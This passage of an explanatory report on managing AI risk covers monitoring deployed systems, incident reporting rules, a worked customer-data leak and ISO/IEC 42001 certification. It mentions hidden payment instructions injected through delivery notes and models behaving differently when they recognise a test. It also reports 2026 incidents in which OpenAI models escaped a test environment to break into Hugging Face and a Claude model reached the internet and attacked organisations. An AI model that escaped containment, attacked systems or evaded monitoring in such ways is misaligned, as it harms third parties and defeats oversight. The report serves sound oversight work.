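Suppose the further tests confirm the 1% rate and the invented assistant goes into full release, with an estimate of 1 disclosure a month and a range of 0.7 to 1.4. New deployers then double its traffic to 4 million conversations a month. The estimate doubles to 2 disclosures a month, exactly the monthly limit, and the range becomes 1.4 to 2.8. The disclosure rate is still 0.5 per million conversations, so a team that watched only the per-million limit would see no reason to reassess.

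Reviews scheduled by date could miss this as well. If traffic grows by 10% a month, the upper estimate passes 2 disclosures in the fourth month. A review after six months would find 3.5 million conversations a month and an upper estimate of 2.5 disclosures. A trigger at 2.8 million conversations a month would warn the developer while the whole range was still below the limit.

Multiplying by the traffic is accurate only if the new conversations resemble the old ones. A new deployer may have more duplicate files or more customers who share a surname, so the developer should measure how often the search fetches the wrong record for that deployer. The developer should also reconsider the options it rejected. On the pessimistic assumption, the second filter would now prevent 0.6 disclosures a month instead of 0.3 and lower the estimate from 2 to 1.4, which may justify the extra interruptions.

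The developer also plans to let the assistant issue refunds. Recalculating the leak estimate cannot cover this change, so the assessment needs a new scenario in which the hazard is a tool that can move money. A caller might pose as a customer and have a refund sent to his own card, or someone might hide an instruction to pay in a delivery note that the assistant later reads. If customers make 40,000 refund requests a month and the assistant sends 0.1% of the payments to the wrong person, it makes 40 wrong payments a month. The limit on disclosures does not apply to wrong payments, so the developer has to set a new limit before it tests the tool.

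Here too, the developer should start with the design. If the code can send a refund only to the card that paid for the order, neither attack can divert the money to a stranger's card, whatever the model writes. The developer still has to repeat the leak tests, because the refund tool may put payment details into the model's input. The developer also needs to set a separate limit on wrongly refused refunds, because a customer who believes the refusal is unlikely to complain.

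## Monitoring a system in use and responding to incidents

The developer of the invented customer-service assistant based its estimate of 1 disclosure a month on conversations its own staff wrote. Real customers write differently, and their records change every day, so the developer has to monitor the assistant in use to find out whether the estimate still holds. Monitoring also provides many of the triggers for a new assessment and sometimes reveals harm that has already happened.

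### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) divides monitoring after release into six kinds. The report comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last column of the table gives one possible measurement for the invented assistant.

| Kind | Question | Measurement for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
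| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of a fixed set of questions that it answers correctly each week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of conversations in which the output filter failed to run |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Share of customers who come back with the same problem within a week |
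| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Number of hidden instructions per 100,000 delivery notes that the search fetches |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Share of logs that the developer deletes by the promised date |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Gap between Polish and English speakers in the share of problems solved, across all deployers |

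The Center's staff asked three language models to propose categories, then drafted a set from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for US federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the points raised in the papers and by participants. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how well any monitoring method works. The search for papers ended in June 2025.

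Participants told the Center that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Others did not know what to do about an anomaly, or where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies share little about incidents, and public incident databases use different inclusion criteria. Rao and colleagues also found that organisations often lack reliable reference answers for checking a live system's replies.

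Human factors had the longest list of gaps, and workshop participants raised it proportionally more often than the papers did. The report suggests that researchers may have neglected the subject. This matters for the assistant because no error appears in the logs when a customer believes a false answer about a refund.

Only some measurements of the assistant can be continuous. Software can check all 2 million conversations a month for a wrong record, but people can read only a small fraction of them.

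### What each method can catch

Most of the other methods depend on logs, the records that software keeps of each conversation. For the assistant, a useful entry would include the time, the customer who logged in, the owner of each record that the search fetched, the filter's result, the reply, and the versions of the model, instructions and settings. Software can compare the logged-in customer with the owners of the records to find every conversation in which the model had someone else's data. But the model's supplier, the developer and the deployer each keep their own logs, so it is hard to reconstruct what happened unless all three store the same conversation number.

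A classifier is a program that sorts conversations automatically, for example into harmless and suspicious ones, and needs little enough computing power to run on all of them. The assistant's output filter is a classifier, but the number of replies it blocks is a poor measure of leaks. In a normal month the filter blocks about 2,019 replies, of which 19 contain a disclosure and 2,000 are false alarms. If the assistant started to leak twice as often, the total would rise to about 2,038, which is well within ordinary variation. Someone has to check the blocked replies to notice the difference, and the total does not include leaks that the filter misses.

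Human reviewers can recognise leaks that a filter would miss, such as an address given as "the flat above the bakery", but they also get tired and overlook things. The developer can measure how much they miss by planting fake disclosures in the conversations they review and counting how many they find.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Reports are especially unreliable for detecting leaks. If an assistant gives away a customer's address, the customer usually doesn't know, and the person who received it may have a reason to keep quiet.

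Repeating a fixed set of test conversations, say every night, shows whether the system has changed. It would reveal when a supplier has updated a model without telling its customers. These tests cannot show whether the system's users have changed, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Rao and colleagues list detecting such deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem in security monitoring.

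Drift detection means checking for changes in a system's inputs or outputs. For example, if the share of questions about medicines grows from 0.5% to 2%, that is 30,000 more conversations a month on a subject the developer may never have assessed. Current data should be compared with data from the period of the last assessment, because a comparison with the previous month can miss a slow change.

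Wrong fetches by the assistant's record search are a particularly good early warning because there are about 2,000 a month. That figure would usually vary by less than 100 by chance, so a rise of 200, or 10%, deserves an investigation. Disclosures are so rare that a 10% rise in them would go undetected for years. The nightly test then helps to locate the cause. If the assistant still leaks in 1% of the test conversations while wrong fetches rise, the developer should check the search and the records before the model.

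A developer should also monitor the AI systems that its own staff use, where METR found gaps at OpenAI in 2026.

### Testing the product that people use

Tests of a live product, like tests before release, have to use the configuration that customers get. Chatbot testers can easily fail to do this if they use a developer interface, which lets other firms' software send messages to the model. These tests are quick to automate, but they may bypass instructions, search tools or safeguards that the public chatbot has.

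Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong through the developer interface and 4% wrong on its website, where it can search for current information. Applying the interface's figure to the website would overstate the website's error rate, and doing the reverse would understate the interface's.

Results from the developer interface still matter to firms that build products on it, because their customers may get answers without those safeguards. The best solution is to test both and report the results separately. The hypothetical developer should test the assistant through a deployer's chat window, logged in as a fake customer. Sending questions straight to the model would not reveal faults in the login, the record search or the way the website displays replies.

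Answers can also go out of date, which no test before release can rule out. An answer about the deadline for registering to vote may be correct in spring and wrong in October, even if the model has not changed. Similarly, the assistant's answers about refunds could become wrong when a deployer shortens its refund period. If nobody updates the test's answer key, the test will count the old rule as correct. The developer therefore needs each deployer to report such changes so that it can correct the key and rerun the test.

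### How many conversations to review

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of conversations and find no disclosures. The true rate may still be above zero. If each conversation has a chance p of containing a disclosure, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the assistant's rate is below its limit of 1 per million, reviewers would therefore have to read 3 million randomly chosen conversations without finding a disclosure. That is a month and a half of traffic, and reading it would take 100,000 hours at two minutes per conversation.

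The developer can review far fewer conversations by reading only the risky ones, those in which the search fetched another customer's data. One conversation in 1,000 is risky. If disclosures happen only in these, a rate of 1 per million conversations equals 1 per 1,000 risky ones, and the required sample falls to 3,000, which takes 100 hours to read. Collecting the sample still takes a month and a half, because only about 2,000 risky conversations occur each month.

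Even when a system meets the limit, a sample of its conversations will often contain a disclosure. At the estimated rate of 1 disclosure a month, which is half the limit, 3,000 risky conversations would contain 1.5 disclosures on average, and the chance of finding none is 22%. If reviewers find one, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so they need a sample of about 4,700 risky conversations to reach the same conclusion.

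Noticing a sharp rise is much easier than proving that a rate is low. Suppose disclosures rise from 1 to 10 a month. The chance that a random sample of the risky conversations includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − share reviewed)^10

| Share of risky conversations reviewed | Conversations a month | Hours of work | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if reviewers miss 30% of disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
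| 10% | 200 | 7 | 65% | 52% |
| 25% | 500 | 17 | 94% | 85% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 33 | 99.9% | 98.7% |

The fourth column assumes that reviewers miss nothing, and the planted disclosures help test that assumption. The larger sample is also preferable because it lets reviewers find disclosures sooner. If they read each day's sample the next morning, they would find the first disclosure after about six days on average with a 50% sample, and after about a month with a 10% sample.

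At the normal rate of one disclosure a month, a 50% sample would catch one every two months on average, so catching one does not prove that the rate has risen. The developer needs to respond to each disclosure as an incident, but it can reserve a full reassessment for a higher count, such as three caught in a month. A 50% sample would reach that count about once in 70 months at the normal rate, and in seven months out of eight if the average rose to 10 disclosures a month.

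The method depends on recognising which conversations are risky. If a clerk has merged two customers into one file, the record's owner matches the logged-in customer, so nothing in the log looks wrong. A random sample of the remaining conversations would be a poor safeguard, because finding no disclosures in 1,000 of them would show only that there are probably fewer than 6,000 a month. It would be better to search the deployer's files for signs of a merger, such as two first names or two current addresses, and treat every conversation that uses such a file as risky.

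### Private data and models out of reach

Monitoring can itself expose people's data. With a 50% sample of the risky conversations, reviewers read a thousand a month, including real names and addresses. Rao and colleagues report that even records without names can identify people through the times and details of their activity. Some tools avoid this by showing only summaries of many conversations, but reviewers can't use those summaries to find a single leak.

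If the developer blacked out all personal details in the assistant's logs, reviewers could no longer see whether an address belonged to the wrong customer. The developer could instead replace each detail with a label such as "address of customer B". A reviewer could then see that the assistant gave customer B's address to customer A, without learning where anyone lives. The software that adds the labels will miss some unusual addresses, so the developer still needs to restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

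The original developer of an open-weight model may have no logs of its use, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Users can also remove its safeguards. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Developers can find uses that leave public traces by watching public forums and software repositories, looking for signs of the model in known malware, and testing popular modified versions. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to rely more on assessment before release, because it may not see later harm and cannot withdraw the model.

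A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is in a better position because it can log every conversation and no supplier can update the model unannounced.

### Duties after release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must monitor these models after release, including inside their own products. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and logging that preserves privacy.

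Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access partly makes up for developers knowing more about their models than outsiders do, though signatories write the criteria for choosing evaluators.

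Developers must also report serious incidents. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made this compulsory for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws of their own. The deadlines for a first report differ:

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
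| Article 73 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for such disruption or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Under the Code, it starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that is slow to trace an attack to its model gets longer to report it, although a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines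 that an incident occurred.

The laws also define incidents differently. California's definition mostly covers events involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside it.

An early report will often be incomplete, and the EU rules allow for this. A signatory's first report covers the basic facts, including the harm, the chain of events and the response so far. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. The signatory keeps its records for at least five years.

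Article 73 is harder to apply at present. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July amendments postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force, but it is difficult to see which systems it could cover before December 2027.

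The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025. A draft came out the following month, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft makes a deployer responsible for reporting if the provider does not respond within 24 hours. This rule is useful for products such as hiring tools, whose users may notice a problem long before the provider does.

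A firm may fear that a report will be used as evidence against it, but the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this with data breach notification, which does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

### What regulators asked OpenAI and Anthropic

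These duties had their first serious test in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act requires "serious" incidents to be reported without undue delay, but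 Euractiv noted that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, the AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

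In November, the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

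*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applies to a model that escapes during a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading, because its signatories recognise that they should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The exemption may still protect the companies in law, but it makes little sense as policy to exempt an experiment once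 the model has broken into somebody else's computers.

In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, civil society groups object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. Answers to the Commission's questions would be easier to verify if companies kept their records in a common form. A much smaller firm could also use the questions to test its incident records. The invented developer's records would need improvement if it could not say how many disclosures it had last year, whom they affected and what it changed afterwards.

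### One disclosure, from detection to corrective action

On a Tuesday morning, a reviewer at the invented developer reads a conversation from the day before. A man had asked where his parcel was, and the assistant replied that it was on its way to "the flat above the bakery" in a nearby town. The log shows that the record belongs to a woman with the same surname. The developer's response might run as follows:

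| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Detect | The reviewer reports the conversation, and an engineer confirms the disclosure from the log |
| 10:30 | Contain | The manager on call stops the assistant from answering delivery questions, and the deployers' staff take them over |
| 10:45 | Report | The developer tells the deployer, which phones the woman |
| 11:30 | Roll back | Engineers save the logs and settings, then restore the last configuration that passed a leak test |
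| Wednesday | Look for more cases | Reviewers read every risky conversation since the last change |
| Thursday | Find the cause | The team works backwards from the reply |
| Following two weeks | Correct and reassess | The team changes the release process, tests the change and updates the risk register |

The manager can act within half an hour because the developer decided beforehand who may switch off part of the assistant. The team contains the problem before investigating it, since another customer could receive an address while engineers are still discussing the cause. Stopping only delivery questions leaves the rest of the service running. If the team did not know which questions were affected, it would have to stop the whole assistant.

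The phone call is urgent because the man may be a violent former partner. Only the woman is likely to know whether he is, and she can protect herself only if someone warns her. The deployer should call her without waiting for a complete explanation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to this breach. Article 73 and the Code do not, because the assistant is not a high-risk system and its developer has no systemic-risk model. The developer handles the data on the deployer's behalf, so it has to inform the deployer of the breach without undue delay. The deployer then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The deployer also has to tell the woman without undue delay if the risk to her is high.

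Engineers save the evidence before the rollback because restoring the old configuration could erase the settings that caused the leak. For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the model's supplier has withdrawn the previous version, the developer cannot roll back to it and may have to keep the feature switched off until it has tested a new version.

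The logs show that wrong fetches rose on Friday evening from about 67 a day to 200. About 740 had occurred by the time the manager stopped the delivery answers. Five reviewers read all of them in five hours and found no other disclosure. That is plausible, since the developer's estimates imply about 0.4 disclosures from 740 wrong fetches. If the fault had continued for a month, the expected number would have been 3, which is above the limit of 2.

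To find the cause, the team keeps asking why. The filter missed the address because the address had no street name or number. The model had the address because the search fetched the wrong record. That happened because an engineer had turned on a setting that looks customers up by surname when an order number contains a typo, and this lookup bypassed the restriction to the logged-in customer's records. No leak test caught the problem because the release software required one for new code but not for a changed setting.

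Turning the setting off corrects this failure, but neither that nor a reprimand would stop another engineer from making a similar change next month. The corrective action is to make the release software treat settings like code and block any change to the record search until it passes a leak test. To check the fix, the team submits a harmless change without a test result, which the software should reject.

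The developer could also have found the fault sooner, because its software compared wrong fetches with their normal level only once a week. A daily comparison would have raised an alarm by Sunday morning, a day before the disclosure, so the developer switches to daily comparisons.

The team also tests the filter on 100 replies written with addresses such as "the flat above the bakery", and it catches only 60. If one address in ten is of this kind and the filter catches 95% of the others, its overall rate is 91.5%. The estimate of remaining disclosures rises from 1 to 1.7 a month, with an upper end of 2.4, so the managers' earlier acceptance of the risk no longer holds. The developer improves the filter until it catches 95% of the unusual addresses too, using new examples for the final test. This brings the estimate back to 1 a month. The head of product lets the assistant answer delivery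 questions again only after this, with the director's agreement.

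## Audits, certificates and what they show

After the leak, the invented developer changed its release software so that no change to the record search can skip the leak test. A business considering buying the customer-service assistant can't easily check that this works, but it can ask for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, in which an outside body states that the developer's management system meets the standard. How much the buyer learns from the certificate depends on what the outside body examined.

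### How a firm gets certified

A firm first has to examine itself through an internal audit and a management review. For the audit, the hypothetical developer might have an engineer from another team pick five releases and ask to see the leak test for each.

The external audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents and decides whether the firm is ready. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and reads records to find out whether people do what the documents require. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. According to Dhiman, it typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. For the hypothetical developer, the cycle might look like this:

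| Month | Step | What the certifier examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stage 1 | Scope, risk criteria, statement of applicability, internal audit and management review |
| 3 | Stage 2 | Whether staff follow the procedures, and whether these work |
| 4 | Certificate issued | The auditors' report and the firm's response to any findings |
| By 16 | First surveillance audit | Part of the system, earlier findings, and changes |
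| About 28 | Second surveillance audit | Other parts of the system, and the same follow-up |
| Before 40 | Renewal audit | The whole system and its record over the three years |

The developer might replace the assistant's model four times in those three years. The certificate would remain valid because the certifier judges how the firm handles a new model and does not approve the model itself.

### Who checks the certifier

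Anyone can sell certificates, so accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust the seller. Each country usually has one accreditation body, which assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial. The Philippine accreditation body, PAB, has certifiers of quality management systems fill in a 59-page form, the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). The certifier submits evidence for each clause, and the assessors record whether the certifier complies or whether they need to check on site.

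ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for organizations that certify management systems. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI (ISO, 2025). Audits for certificates issued before then did not have to follow the AI rules.

The final draft of these rules, from ISO (2025), bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audit, even under another name. An auditor can tell the invented developer that its leak test has a gap but can't recommend a specific fix, because the same certifier would be judging its own advice the next year.

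The draft also requires a certifier to define what its auditors must know about the client's field of AI, such as language processing, and about the sector where the AI is used, such as healthcare or retail. No single auditor needs all of this knowledge, so a team can combine a management auditor with a specialist in language models.

Audit time depends partly on how many people take part in the AI life cycle. That number helps estimate how many interviews an auditor needs, but it is a poor guide to possible harm, because twelve people could run an assistant that handles 2 million conversations a month.

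Some certificates are fake. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024) estimated that the operators of its public database, CertSearch, detect 20,000 fakes a year. At the time, the database held about half of the world's 2.4 million certificates, so a buyer who can't find a supplier's certificate there should ask the certifier before assuming fraud.

### What an auditor samples and how findings are graded

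An auditor has a few days and cannot read everything. Suppose the invented developer made 60 releases last year and 3 of them skipped the leak test. If the auditor picks 10 releases at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 3 is:

1 − (50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 43%

If the pattern stayed the same, the initial audit and the two surveillance audits together would have an 81% chance of finding a skipped test. With 12 skipped tests instead of 3, a single audit would have a 91% chance. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting frequent lapses than rare ones. These figures assume that the auditor picks the releases. If the developer's staff choose which ten to show, the chance could be close to zero.

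When auditors find that a firm has not met a requirement, they grade the nonconformity as major or minor. ERA's *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of a major nonconformity as one that "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results". Several minor nonconformities about the same issue can also add up to a major one. The blog Pragmatic Quality (2021) gives a simpler distinction, in which a major nonconformity is a failure of the system and any other is minor.

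Advisera's *Major vs. minor nonconformities in the certification audit* gives examples from information security, such as a management review that never took place, or daily backups that staff made only a few times a month. Findings at the hypothetical developer might receive these grades:

| Finding | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten sampled releases has no leak test | Minor | The process usually works |
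| Six of ten have no leak test | Major | The process does not control releases |
| Top management has never reviewed the system | Major | The firm has missed an entire requirement |
| The risk register is out of date, a manager accepted a risk without signing, and a quarterly test was late | Possibly major | All three concern risk assessment, so the cause may be systemic |
| The assistant disclosed one address, and staff followed the incident procedure | None | The firm's limit allows for a few disclosures, and the response worked |

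Before issuing the certificate, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor nonconformity, the firm needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, and the auditor checks the result at the next visit.

A certifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to grade findings leniently. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, has published answers to certifiers' questions. In them, it objects to one certifier's own definition of a "major" nonconformity, which covered only findings with a crucial impact. It also points out that auditors are not allowed to record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", which would let the client ignore it.

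The official definition of a major nonconformity may be too lenient. One questioner complained to European Accreditation that under the 2011 edition of the rules, failing to fulfil a requirement of the standard was enough for a major nonconformity. Now the auditor also has to show an effect on the system's intended results. The questioner wanted the failure to count as major even when its effect is unclear. The current rule seems reasonable for a missing signature, but less so for a missing leak test, because without the test nobody knows what the effect was.

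### Who holds a certificate

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and says it was the first major cloud provider to do so. The certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other companies; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

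The auditors recorded no nonconformity in what they examined, which is a good but narrow result. The services could still have made harmful errors, and Amazon's certificate for Bedrock does not cover how another company trained a model that Bedrock offers.

AI CERTs, which sells AI qualifications, says Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic are certified. A buyer still has to check the scope of each certificate.

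The number of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, is probably still small. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, an announcement from the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025. The survey is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. Of the total, 1,611,729 certificates are for ISO 9001 (quality), 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (safety at work). The remaining certificates, about 330,000, are split between ISO/IEC 42001 and the other standards in the survey, including much older ones such as ISO/IEC 27001.

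### What a certificate proves

According to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, certification is a way to provide assurance that an organisation has implemented a system in line with its own policy and the standard. For the hypothetical developer, a certificate would be fairly good evidence that someone is responsible for the risk of a leak, and that the firm assesses it repeatedly and corrects its failures.

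Because the standard lets each firm set such limits, the certificate would not show whether 2 disclosures a month is strict enough. A competitor could set its limit at 50, meet it every month and get the same certificate, although its product might expose 25 times as many people.

The certificate also does not show that a particular model is safe. According to the preview of the published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), a firm that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a product certification scheme, which has separate rules. The scheme can use the management system certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating tests. A label that calls the assistant itself "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is therefore wrong.

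The certificate's legal value depends on local law. It gives no presumption of conformity in the EU. In the United States, Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for a legal defence, but Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so the certificate has lost this possible use.

Defenders of certification can reply that critics expect it to do a different job. They can argue for assessing the process behind a model because a good process applies to every version, while testing one version provides little information about the next. A hospital that buys software from 80 suppliers can't audit them all, but it can at least use certificates to identify those that have let an outsider examine their records. An upcoming audit also puts pressure on managers to fix problems. Pragmatic Quality describes firms that set up demanding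 procedures to resolve major nonconformities found in internal audits before the external auditor arrives.

There is a good case for certification as a minimum requirement, but it is weaker for the largest risks. If a firm has an orderly process for assessing biological risks but its tests are too easy, it will document its work well and still underestimate the risks. An auditor who knows management systems may not notice, and the certificate may make others less inclined to check.

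### What happened with older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of whether it reduces harm. Researchers have studied the older standards for longer, and their findings are more favourable than a sceptic might expect.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel examined nearly 1,000 companies in California. They matched firms that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not, and followed both groups. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and among surviving firms, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so the researchers were partly testing for side effects, and they found clearer benefits for the firms than for their workers' safety.

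Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001 in the United States using government data on pollution. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) covers about 3,700 facilities and finds that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental rules. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) covers more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and finds that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after accounting for each facility's history and the fact that facilities choose whether to join. These studies are the most encouraging evidence for AI, because ISO 14001 also lets a firm set its own targets.

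An average can hide big differences between certified firms. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities that all held ISO 14001 certificates. Facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance afterwards than those that had implemented it superficially. Both groups had passed their audits, so an outsider could not have told them apart from the certificate alone.

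The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is weaker. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Carol Hsu, Tawei Wang and Ang Lu, 2016) found no significant improvement in financial performance, but financial performance is a poor measure of security. Counting break-ins would be better, but many firms do not disclose them, and a certified firm may detect more of them because it looks harder.

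In nearly all these studies, firms decide for themselves whether to seek certification, so certified firms may already differ from the others in ways that affect the results. Suppose that 100 well-run firms have 2 incidents each a year and 100 badly run firms have 6. Eighty of the well-run firms and 20 of the badly run ones get certificates, which have no effect on incidents. The certified firms will then average 2.8 incidents and the others 5.2, so certification will appear to have cut incidents by 46%. Matching helps when researchers can observe the differences between firms, but some differences, such as a conscientious new manager, are hard to observe. The survival result in California is especially open to this doubt, since a company that expects to close next year is unlikely to start work on a certificate.

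Selection can still help a buyer. In the example, the certificate has no effect, but it is a useful sign of a well-run firm. If large customers required it in every contract, all 200 firms would get certified and average 4 incidents, and the certificate would no longer distinguish between them. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers already ask for proof of compliance when they take on a vendor, so ISO/IEC 42001 may be becoming such a requirement.

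The best evidence on auditors themselves comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

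Certifiers of AI management systems also depend on clients who choose and pay them. Accreditation makes gross dishonesty riskier than it was in Gujarat, so false reporting is probably less common. But the repeat audits used there would also suit AI well. An accreditation body could pick a few certified developers each year, send a different team to repeat part of the audit, and compare the findings.

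Other lessons are harder to apply to AI. A chimney emits much the same substances from one year to the next, and a regulator can measure them, whereas an AI developer may change its model every few months and holds most of the data on the harm. If a certified AI firm reported fewer incidents than its rivals, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had caused fewer or had only detected fewer.

### Evaluations and ratings

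Outside evaluators test what a certificate doesn't cover. AISI used its cyber range to find that GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened network, which no auditor could have learned from OpenAI's procedures. But a capability test doesn't show whether the developer will act on the result, and evaluators have to repeat it for the next model. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report came closer to auditing the developer's reasoning, but it depended on access that Anthropic chose to give.

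Independent ratings compare developers with one another. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each point would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative risk tolerance, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that a company has set one.

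A low score can mean that a company does little to manage risk or publishes little about what it does. The criteria also reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, which draws on aviation and nuclear power. A developer will lose points if it says it doubts that anyone can meaningfully quantify the risk of a rare catastrophe.

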